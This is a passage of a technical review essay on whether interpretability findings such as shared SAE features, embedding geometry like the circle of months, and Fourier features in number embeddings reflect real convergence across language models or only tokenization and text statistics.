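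Heap and colleagues explain the chess result by arguing that useful chess concepts needn't be sparse, whereas a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful. Another difference is probably at least as important. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on where all the pieces stand, and a model given only a list of moves has to compute their positions from the whole game. No single move corresponds to a fork the way the token "bank" corresponds to the word. Random weights can preserve a token's identity but are very unlikely to keep track of a chessboard. Automatic scores for text features don't separate these cases, because they rate a feature that detects a word as highly as one that detects something the model had to compute.

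Another test is whether retraining an SAE produces the same features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starts. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated this with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the SAEs could still get high interpretability scores.

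This result seems to conflict with the idea that SAEs on random models mostly find tokens. The vector for "bank" is the same in every run, so every run should find it. One possible explanation is that these dictionaries had only 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a trained model, tokens share learned components, such as being plural, that each run can find. Tokens in a random model share very little, so each run may learn a different selection or mixture of them. If so, runs on a random model should agree much more when the dictionary is larger than the vocabulary. Heap and colleagues used such a dictionary for Pythia-6.9B, with about 262,000 features.

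The stable features in the trained GPT-2 ranged from single words to broader concepts, so a feature can be stable without being abstract. The unstable features were more often surface patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

Untrained models also fail tests that require a feature to group related tokens. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small sets of a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. In three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, the average detection score was 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. An unsupervised search of the untrained models found only one feature, which grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". In random embeddings, "pain" is no more likely to be near "grief" than near "Tuesday". But models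 can learn such groupings from which words occur near each other, so passing this test may require only simple text statistics.

Tests of what features do are harder for an untrained model to pass. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed "plural" features from the subject noun in prompts such as "the men in the park", and Pythia-70M then produced singular verbs. Removing a feature from an untrained model would also change its output, but it couldn't disrupt the model's grammar in this way because the model hasn't learned any.

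### Matching features across models

A universality claim needs evidence from at least two models. Lan and colleagues compared pairs of language models with the same tokenizer, in four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs in which either feature fires most strongly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have none in common.
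3. Discard pairs in which several features match the same partner.
4. Compare the directions of the remaining features in the two models.

The last step used two scores. RSA, which earlier compared inputs, here compares features. It measures whether features that lie close together in one model also do so in the other. SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds combinations of dimensions that correlate across the pairs, and averages these correlations. Neither score changes if one model's whole space is rotated.

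Middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. These scores cover only the feature pairs left after filtering, typically about 20%. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, filtering out features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94.

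In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the two Gemma-2 models and found a similar peak of 0.73, again in the middle layers. Paired features fired most alike in some early and late layers, but the early layers had an SVCCA of only about 0.35, so two models can have features that fire on the same tokens without arranging them the same way.

Random pairing is a weak baseline for input effects because, like the rotated neurons in the previous section, it can't separate token detectors from deeper features. The second step keeps only pairs that share a top token, which favours token detectors.

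The comparisons within categories of meaning have the same problem. For words about emotions, Lan and colleagues matched 24 features between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and got an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. They had selected these features by their top tokens. Four of the features in each model fired on "pain", and others on "smile", "love" or "hate". The high score suggests that the two models not only have features for the same words but also arrange them in similar ways. That similarity could still come from which words appear near these ones in ordinary text.

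### What the random-weights baseline shows

Lan and colleagues ran one comparison with an untrained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights but the original embeddings, then applied the same four steps to both. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters, and the similarity scores were very low, even between matching layers. They conclude that their method detects the models' computational structure and not just the sparsity of the text.

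The low scores are less striking because these SAEs also produced low scores when both models were trained. Lan and colleagues had trained them on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public SAEs in their main Pythia experiments. With SAEs of this quality, typically only 2% to 4% of pairs survived, even between trained models. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M from different random starts had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 for matching layers. When Lan and colleagues compared one of their SAEs with a public one for the same trained model, they found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. A very low score is therefore only moderate evidence that two models have little in common.

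The third step may also have removed some real matches. A trained model can have many features for "the", each for a different context, while a random model may have only one. All the trained features would then match that one feature, and the filter would discard those matches.

A larger problem is that the baseline compares a trained model with a random one. To measure how much similarity the input alone produces, we would need to compare two models that share the input but nothing they have learned. Suppose SAEs on untrained models find detectors for common tokens, while SAEs on trained models mostly find detectors for common pairs of tokens. Two untrained models would then match well, as would two trained ones, but a trained model would match an untrained one badly. That low score would be correct, but the trained models might still share only a list of common token pairs. With CKA, too,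 untrained networks can score high with each other and low with trained ones.

The obvious control is to run the same four steps on two untrained models with different random weights and embeddings. If the features were pure token detectors, the pairing step would match the two "bank" detectors because they fire together. But the detectors' directions would be independent random vectors, so SVCCA should be about the same for the correct pairs as for random ones. N-gram features might raise it a little, because features that share a token could have similar directions within each model.

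If this prediction is right, token identity can explain why features in different models fire together, but not an SVCCA score of 0.70. Lan and colleagues are then probably right that the tokens alone don't force that similarity. A comparison with an untrained model still would not show whether the similarity comes from simple statistics of the training text.

A different control would be to keep the trained models but replace each activation with the average activation for that token over many texts, then train new SAEs and repeat the comparison. "Bank" would then have the same vector in "river bank" and "bank statement". Averaging removes everything that depends on context but keeps what each model has learned about individual words. If the Gemma models still scored near 0.70 with averaged activations, the original score would be no evidence that they process context in similar ways.

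## How far do tokenization and text statistics fix the embeddings that models share?

Language models trained on ordinary text probably learn much the same things about individual words, because a word's embedding depends heavily on which other words appear near it. For some groups of words, researchers can now predict the shape of the embeddings just from counts of how often words appear together. But these counts don't determine the orientation of the whole space, and models trained on similar kinds of text sometimes arrange the same tokens differently.

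### Which words get an embedding

The tokenizer determines which words have their own embedding. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which is split into "Emi" and "lee", so the model has to assemble it from those parts. Of nearly half a million first names, 23,095 are single tokens in at least one of 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 are single tokens in all 12.

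Researchers who compare embeddings across tokenizers can use only the tokens that the models share, which are mostly common words. Common words have the most stable statistics, so the comparison may overstate how similar the embeddings are across the full vocabularies.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared the embeddings of 7,460 shared names in 17 models from seven families. The average CKA was 0.694 within families and 0.544 between them. Unless they corrected for the bias in CKA, both averages overstate the similarity, since two unrelated sets of random 4,096-dimensional vectors would score about 0.35 on this many names. The gap between the averages doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a tokenizer, because models in one family usually also share a design and much of their training data.

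The fourteen models in *TokSuite* (2025) differ in their tokenizers but start from the same initial weights, including the same initial embedding for any token they share. Any similarity between their final embeddings could therefore be left over from this shared initialization.

### From counts to vectors

Let P_i be how often word i occurs and P_ij how often words i and j occur near each other. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, measure the departure from this with

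M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

A pair that occurs together four times as often as chance gets 2(4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 1.2, and an unrelated pair gets 0. Word2vec and similar methods learn word vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce the table of these values, M. If each row of W is a word vector, then WWᵀ ≈ M. The columns of the solution W are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

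The counts therefore fix the dot product of every pair of word vectors, but not the vectors, since rotating them all together leaves these dot products, WWᵀ, unchanged. Two word2vec models trained on the same text should have a CKA close to 1 even if their coordinates are completely different.

Something similar seems to happen in language models, which learn to predict the next token instead of fitting M. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 48 tokens. The distance between two tokens' embeddings closely tracked how much their typical contexts differed, provided the model fitted the data well.

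### Embeddings in related and unrelated models

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Models in each family share a tokenizer. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of tokens in a random sample of 20,000, then correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and most of Llama 3 but low for Gemma 2, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

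The larger Llama 3 models have separate embedding tables for input and output. The output table holds an "unembedding" for each token, which the model compares with the final residual stream to score that token as the next one. Smaller Llamas use one table for both. In the models with separate tables, the unembeddings agreed closely with those of other Llamas, but the input embeddings didn't. A plausible reason is that tokens likely to appear in the same places need similar unembeddings, whereas the first layers can compensate for an unusual arrangement of the input embeddings. If so, the agreement between models with a single table may come largely from that table's use in predicting the output.

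Lee and colleagues also compared each token's immediate surroundings by writing its embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and measuring how similar the weights were in two models. If all the weights were equal, two models that shared eight of the ten neighbours would score 0.8. Most tokens scored high in all three families, even in Gemma 2. Gröger, Wen and Brbić also found that close neighbours matched across models more reliably than overall structure did.

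Some of these models share an ancestor as well as a tokenizer. Each instruction-tuned Llama is a further-trained copy of a base model, and the two correlated at nearly 1. Meta has also said it made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model and training them partly on the outputs of larger Llamas. Shared ancestry is less of a concern for GPT-2, though its four sizes were trained on the same collection of web pages.

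Lee and colleagues tested whether the agreement extends to the hidden layers by transferring steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map A from one model's unembeddings to another's, then added αAv to the second model's residual stream, where v is the first model's steering vector and α sets the strength. They tested toxicity in GPT-2 and seven behaviours in Llama 3, including refusal and sycophancy. In most cases the transferred vector worked about as well as one made for the second model.

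This is useful, but it's weak evidence of shared computation. Adding a word's unembedding to the residual stream at any layer tends to make that word more likely, and steering vectors seem to work partly this way. One vector made Llama prefer immediate rewards, and in late layers its reverse was close to the unembeddings of "wait", "delay" and "future". So the map may transfer little more than a list of words to promote. The main Llama example also steers the 8B model with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, which were derived from it.

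Models from different families agree less than models from the same family. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) took 45,000 tokens shared by three families of multilingual models and counted how many of each token's 100 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Two XLM-R models shared up to 60, and mT5 models typically shared 20 to 30. The smallest BLOOM model shared 5 to 10 with the others, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

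XLM-R and mT5 also organise their tokens differently. In mT5, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.6 writing systems on average and were often translations of it. In XLM-R, they came from 1.6 on average and were mostly related words in the same language. Wen-Yi and Mimno couldn't identify the cause, because the two model families differ in design, training method and corpus. But training on a lot of multilingual web text doesn't always produce the same arrangement.

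### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February are about as closely associated as July and August.

For example, suppose M for the four seasons is 1 between a season and itself, 0.4 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones.

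| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right. A matrix like this is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves around the cycle, known as Fourier modes, whatever numbers it contains.

| Mode | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
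|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The constant mode is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it. Scaling each of the others to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embeddings:

- spring (0.71, 0, 0.22)
- summer (0, 0.71, −0.22)
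- autumn (−0.71, 0, 0.22)
- winter (0, −0.71, −0.22)

In the first two coordinates, the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle. The third coordinate moves them alternately up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this shape for the months.

The symmetry guarantees the waves, but the circle also depends on neighbouring seasons being more closely associated than opposite ones. If neighbouring seasons scored 0 and opposite seasons 0.4, the alternating mode would have an eigenvalue of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for the circle. The embeddings would then mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

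Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on word vectors they computed from Wikipedia and on activations inside Gemma 2 2B. Both showed the predicted circle. Years form an open curve because they don't repeat in a cycle, and the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.

### Taking out the pairs of months

To remove the evidence that pairs of months provide, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence matrix to the value expected by chance. The paper describes this as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they edited the matrix directly. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the original co-occurrences.

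Co-occurrences with other words still carry the information. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. The edit changed only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, and 1,000 dimensions are too few to store individual entries, so the vectors can only encode patterns that many words share. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

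This makes the circle hard to avoid. Two corpora might share no sentences, yet "skiing" might still often appear near "December" in both. So finding the circle in models trained on different text doesn't rule out word counts as the cause.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from cycles to other symmetries. If a set of operations, such as rotations, can be applied to a pair of words without changing how often they occur together, then the embeddings consist of that set's basic patterns, which play the role that Fourier modes play for cycles.

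One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing two chords by the same amount, or inverting both, should leave their co-occurrence unchanged. A matrix with exactly this symmetry explained 82% of the variance in the real co-occurrence matrix, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The theory predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, matched its own version of the prediction with a similarity of 0.91.

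The evidence from astronomy is more mixed. In the language model Mistral Large 2, the activations for 188 stars and constellations lie roughly on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky (cosine similarity 0.92, against 0.12 when the objects are shuffled). Storan and colleagues looked for the same sphere in the word counts of four astronomy books and got 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had chosen those four from 24 because objects close together in the sky tended to be mentioned together in them, which is nearly the same as having a sphere in the embeddings. The theory also predicts finer patterns, which are a fairer test. The books scored only 0.39 on those, against 0.27 for shuffled objects.

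Storan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these three families because of their symmetry, and that many groups of words will have none.

### Changing which tokens are shared

If shared tokens force similarity, changing which tokens are shared should change the similarity. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested this within bilingual models in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained 24 models about the size of GPT-2 small, pairing English with each of six other languages. Each pair was tested in four settings, in which the two languages shared all their common tokens, only the half closest in meaning, only the half furthest apart in meaning, or none. The text and its division into tokens stayed the same throughout. To separate English "pie" from Spanish "pie" (foot), they gave the Spanish token a new ID, and therefore its own embedding.

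They then averaged each token's sixth-layer vectors separately in each of its two languages. They compared the 500 tokens whose meanings were closest across the languages with the 500 whose meanings were furthest apart. When the languages shared no tokens, the tokens close in meaning still had more similar vectors, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, so some alignment came from the text alone. When the languages shared only the tokens with different meanings, the result reversed for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. The vectors of tokens with unrelated meanings were more similar, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations, just because those tokens had the same number in both languages. For Spanish and German there was no clear difference.

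Sharing tokens still helped the models transfer between languages when those tokens had different meanings in each. Kallini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in the second language, where guessing would score 33%. In Spanish, the models scored 75% with all tokens shared, 75% with only the tokens that differ in meaning shared, and 43% with none shared. In Arabic, the corresponding scores were 61%, 49% and 33%.

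The earlier algebra suggests why shared tokens help align English and Spanish embeddings. Words in the two languages have similar patterns of co-occurrence, but without shared tokens, little determines how one set of vectors is rotated relative to the other. Shared tokens help constrain that rotation, even when they are badly matched.

### Similar shapes in different orientations

Two separately trained models each have their own embedding table, so they are like two languages with no tokens in common. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann, an independent researcher, tested whether features transfer between models that differ only in their random initialization. McCann trained ten tiny transformers to keep track of nested brackets, five with identical input and output weights and five with no weights in common. McCann also used nine public Pythia-70M models.

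An SAE trained on one model failed on the others, whether or not they shared input and output weights. In the inner layers its reconstructions were mostly worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then found the rotation that best lined up two models' activations on one batch of text. With this rotation applied, the SAE explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the tiny models and 85% to 99% in Pythia.

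The bracket task uses only nine tokens and six position signals, so the shared input fixes at most 15 of the 64 directions in the residual stream. This may explain why sharing input and output weights didn't help. A language model with a large vocabulary might behave differently.

Shared weights mattered for steering. Among the five models that had them, one of three steering vectors transferred cleanly and another worked at four times the dose. In Pythia, all three vectors changed other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the source model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure gives only the size of a change, not its direction. These tests used unrotated vectors, so they don't show whether the rotation would fix the problem.

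The general idea is plausible, since the counts are equally consistent with any orientation. The evidence that the *features* match is weaker. In the tiny models, the SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance, so good reconstruction after rotation is only weak evidence of matching features. A more direct measure is whether the same features fire at the same places. In Pythia, the correlation between their firing was at most 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after.

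One result also conflicts with the main claim. McCann reports that the SAEs' feature directions already matched between Pythia models before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the models differed by a random rotation, the best matches should have been below 0.2. Perhaps all the SAEs started from the same random dictionary and training barely changed it. Until someone replicates the work, it is best read as preliminary evidence that the models' activations have similar shapes, not that the models have learned the same features.

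### Is structure fixed by the data trivial?

Karkada and colleagues attribute universality to text statistics. In their account, models of different designs form the same circles because their training text contains the same symmetry. They see this common cause in the data as the explanation the universality hypothesis needed for why separate networks agree.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, draws a more sceptical lesson. Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that a linear decoder can read a place's coordinates, or the year a historical figure died, from Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz ran the same kind of decoder on fixed word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) and the typical error for places. Each entity vector represents one Wikipedia article, so these vectors already distinguish places or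 people with the same name.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death | Median error, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Entity vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km |

Fixed vectors recover much of the structure, and Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone can't show that a model represents the world. Countries differ in vocabulary, and knowing only which country a place is in would predict its position with an R² of about 0.96. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing that continent's average position.

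The language models have an advantage that R² understates. Pythia predicts coordinates with about the same R² as the entity vectors, but its typical error is half as large. Barenholtz accepts that this could reflect either richer word associations or something different in kind.

Such structure reflects the language the models have in common more than a particular set of documents. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the overall geometry of the unembeddings stayed much the same when the training text changed from the Pile to C4, another large collection. Overall geometry is a crude measure and wouldn't change even if all the tokens swapped places. The month experiment is stronger evidence, because it suggests that almost any large body of English would produce the circle.

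The two sides mostly agree about the facts, but they look for different evidence. The data-based explanation gains support when counts predict a model's geometry in advance, as they did for the months of the year. It would lose support if models trained on text with the same counts had different geometry. XLM-R and mT5 could be such a case if their corpora have similar counts. Barenholtz instead points to tests that can't be done with averaged word vectors, such as interventions that change a model's behaviour, or stories in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same.

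I side with the sceptics on how much these findings are worth as evidence, though the data-based explanation is probably correct. We can predict the circle of months without looking inside a model, so finding it in two models is forced convergence. How models use the circle could be stronger evidence. In fixed word vectors, "May" sits off the circle because the word has another meaning. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma 2 2B moves it back into place over successive layers, which requires context. Working out that five months after November is April also requires more than knowing which months occur together. If two separately trained models did this by the same steps, both sides should count it as universality. Arithmetic on numbers, whose embeddings also contain periodic patterns, allows the same kind of test.

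## What do number representations show about trivial and non-trivial convergence?

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2-XL's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 contain regular waves. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the embeddings of other pretrained models looked similar. A wave of period 10 means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, so that part is the same for 7, 17 and 27. This could help with addition, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added.

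Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn these waves, or Fourier features, in pretraining and then use them to add. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) called the wave structure almost perfectly universal. They compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight. The embeddings of 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces did not match across models in this way.

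This baseline shows that numbers differ from other tokens, but not why. Word pieces have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect waves in a list of them. Numbers are also unusual in how often people write them, and random word pieces don't control for that. Fu and colleagues used the raw frequency of each number in the training text as a baseline.

### The spectrum and the raw counts

Take the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(999) in numerical order. For each frequency ν, Fu and colleagues compute

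F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn), with N = 1,000.

The power ‖F(ν)‖² measures how strongly the embeddings follow a wave of period 1/ν. For period 2, the exponential in F(ν) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. F(ν) is therefore √N/2 times the difference between the average embeddings of even and odd numbers, so a spike at period 2 means only that these averages differ.

They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the classical word vectors GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appeared when they replaced each embedding with a single number, the token's frequency in the training text.

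The counts are periodic because people like round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. People round when they don't know the exact figure or don't need it, and they sell things in tens and celebrate tenth anniversaries. In a regression that controlled for size and other kinds of roundness, multiples of 10 were about 12 times as frequent as other numbers. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) found that roundness also predicts how often numbers occur in Dutch, German and French text.

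A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce all the reported spikes. Suppose every number occurs equally often, except that each multiple of 10 occurs more often by the same amount. A wave has the same value at every multiple of 10 if its frequency is 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 or 5/10. The extra counts add up at these frequencies and cancel at all others, which produces five equally tall spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The spike at period 2 can therefore appear without a preference for even numbers. An added preference for multiples of 5 would make the spikes at periods 5 and 2.5 taller, which may be why researchers report those more often than the one at 3.3.

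### A stricter test

Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence. They also tested for a stronger property, which they call geometric convergence. It means that a linear classifier can find n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embedding of n alone. For T = 2 the classifier has to separate even numbers from odd ones, and for T = 10 it has to find the last digit. They fitted the classifier on some of the numbers and tested it on the rest.

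They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. A κ of 85 at T = 10 means the classifier gets 86.5% of last digits right.

For a controlled comparison, they trained models of up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Gated DeltaNet is a recent recurrent design, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older one. Recurrent models read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward.

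| | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | κ, T = 2 | κ, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Raw counts | yes | chance | chance |

No cut-off on raw frequency can separate even numbers from odd ones, because small numbers are so much more common than large ones. In the British National Corpus, 1 occurs 302,676 times, 2 occurs 180,079 times, 3 occurs 98,035 times and 100 occurs 14,819 times. Even numbers are still more common on average than odd numbers in the same range.

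Comparing the embeddings with the counts is slightly unfair, because the classifier gets 1,024 numbers from an embedding in these models but only one from a count. The LSTM is a better comparison for the transformer because its embeddings are the same length. Its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

### How a spike can fail to separate anything

Fu and colleagues prove that the power at a given period can be as large as you like while a linear classifier does barely better than guessing. A version of their construction with four numbers shows how. Let n run from 0 to 3, let r = n mod 2 (0 for even, 1 for odd) and let m = floor(n/2), which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Make the embedding a single number,

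e(n) = r + Bm.

| | e(0) | e(1) | e(2) | e(3) | Even mean | Odd mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

With B = 0.1, a threshold at 0.5 separates the even numbers from the odd ones. With B = 10, the order along the line is even, odd, even, odd, and no single threshold classifies more than three of the four correctly. But the odd mean exceeds the even mean by 1 in both cases, so the power at period 2 is 1 in both.

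The difference comes from how much numbers in the same class vary. Fisher's ratio, the variance between class means divided by the variance within classes, is 100 for B = 0.1 and 0.01 for B = 10. With more numbers, the best classifier's accuracy gets closer to chance. In Fu and colleagues' full construction, it is at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which is 10.9% for the last digits of the numbers 0 to 999. In the trained models, the LSTM's Fisher ratio for T = 10 was about a hundredth of the transformer's, although the LSTM's spike was larger.

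The theorem is about the power at one period, but a visible spike also has to stand out from neighbouring periods. In the example with B = 10, the power is 1 at period 2 and 50 at period 4, so nobody looking at the spectrum would notice the power at period 2. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that a visible spike can mislead, but the LSTM and the raw counts show that it can.

The other half of the theorem is slightly too strong. It states that no linear classifier can beat chance without power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd means are both 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a classifier that labels negative values even and positive values odd gets four of the six right. Equal means do prevent a linear classifier from separating the classes perfectly, so the spike is necessary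 for κ scores near 100.

### Taking the text apart

To find out what produces geometric convergence, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text.

- Unigram Replace swaps every number token for one drawn at random according to how common each number is. The frequencies survive, but a number no longer has anything to do with its surroundings.
- Swap Numbers replaces the numbers in a document with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, in their original order. Numbers keep their usual neighbours among other numbers but lose their connection with the words.
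- Isolate-k leaves the text alone but stops the model from seeing more than k numbers at once.
- The short-context versions cut the text into windows of 2 to 64 tokens, down from 1,024.

The spectrum hardly changed in any of them. The classifier's results changed a great deal.

| Training text | κ, T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers at once | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
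| At most 2 numbers at once | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| 1 number at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | chance |

Unigram Replace is the most useful of these for separating the two kinds of convergence. It applies the frequency baseline to a full-sized transformer, with embeddings as long as any other model's, and produces only spikes. The spikes probably survive because these models use the same embedding table for input and output. To predict "100" more often than "101", the model needs embeddings that reflect how common each number is, which is enough to make them periodic.

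Spectral convergence is clearly forced, because anyone can predict it by counting tokens. Geometric convergence is more mixed, because counts of which words occur near each other are simple statistics too. Fu and colleagues built one set of number vectors from such counts alone, using positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), and it reached a κ of 27.1. Word2vec reached 29.3. A transformer given only two tokens at a time, which can learn little more than which tokens follow which, reached 40.6. So a model that has learned only simple statistics can get a good part of the way to 85. Getting the rest of the way seems to require longer contexts and several numbers in the context.

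Isolate-k also shortens the context, so it doesn't cleanly measure what other numbers contribute. Numbers make up 1.8% of the words in Woodin and colleagues' corpus, or about one in 56. If web text is similar, the one-number segments were on average roughly as long as the 64-token windows. Most of the gap between the windows' score of 72.0 and the segments' 45.0 would then come from numbers appearing together, as in a list of dates or prices.

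### Same text, different models

The LSTM doesn't show geometric convergence, even though it was trained on the same text. This is the study's best evidence that this kind of similarity isn't trivial, because if the text alone forced it, every model trained on that text should show it. Fu and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, comparing the usual AdamW with the newer Muon. Mamba-2 is another recurrent design. The figures are κ at T = 10.

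| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

Neither optimizer is best for every design. Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but giving it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised κ from chance to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. Fu and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that without these connections, the information in an embedding must pass through all twelve layers before it can affect the prediction, so training does little to arrange the embeddings neatly. The 4-layer result counts somewhat against this.

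Passing the same test is also a weaker kind of agreement than "geometric" suggests. Ten tight clusters of numbers, one for each last digit, are linearly separable in almost any arrangement if there are enough dimensions. Two models could therefore both score 85 with their clusters in different positions relative to each other. Fu and colleagues don't compare these positions between models. Štefánik and colleagues come closer to doing so with RSA, and found that number embeddings matched better across models than random word pieces did, but their scores would include any similarity that comes from frequency.

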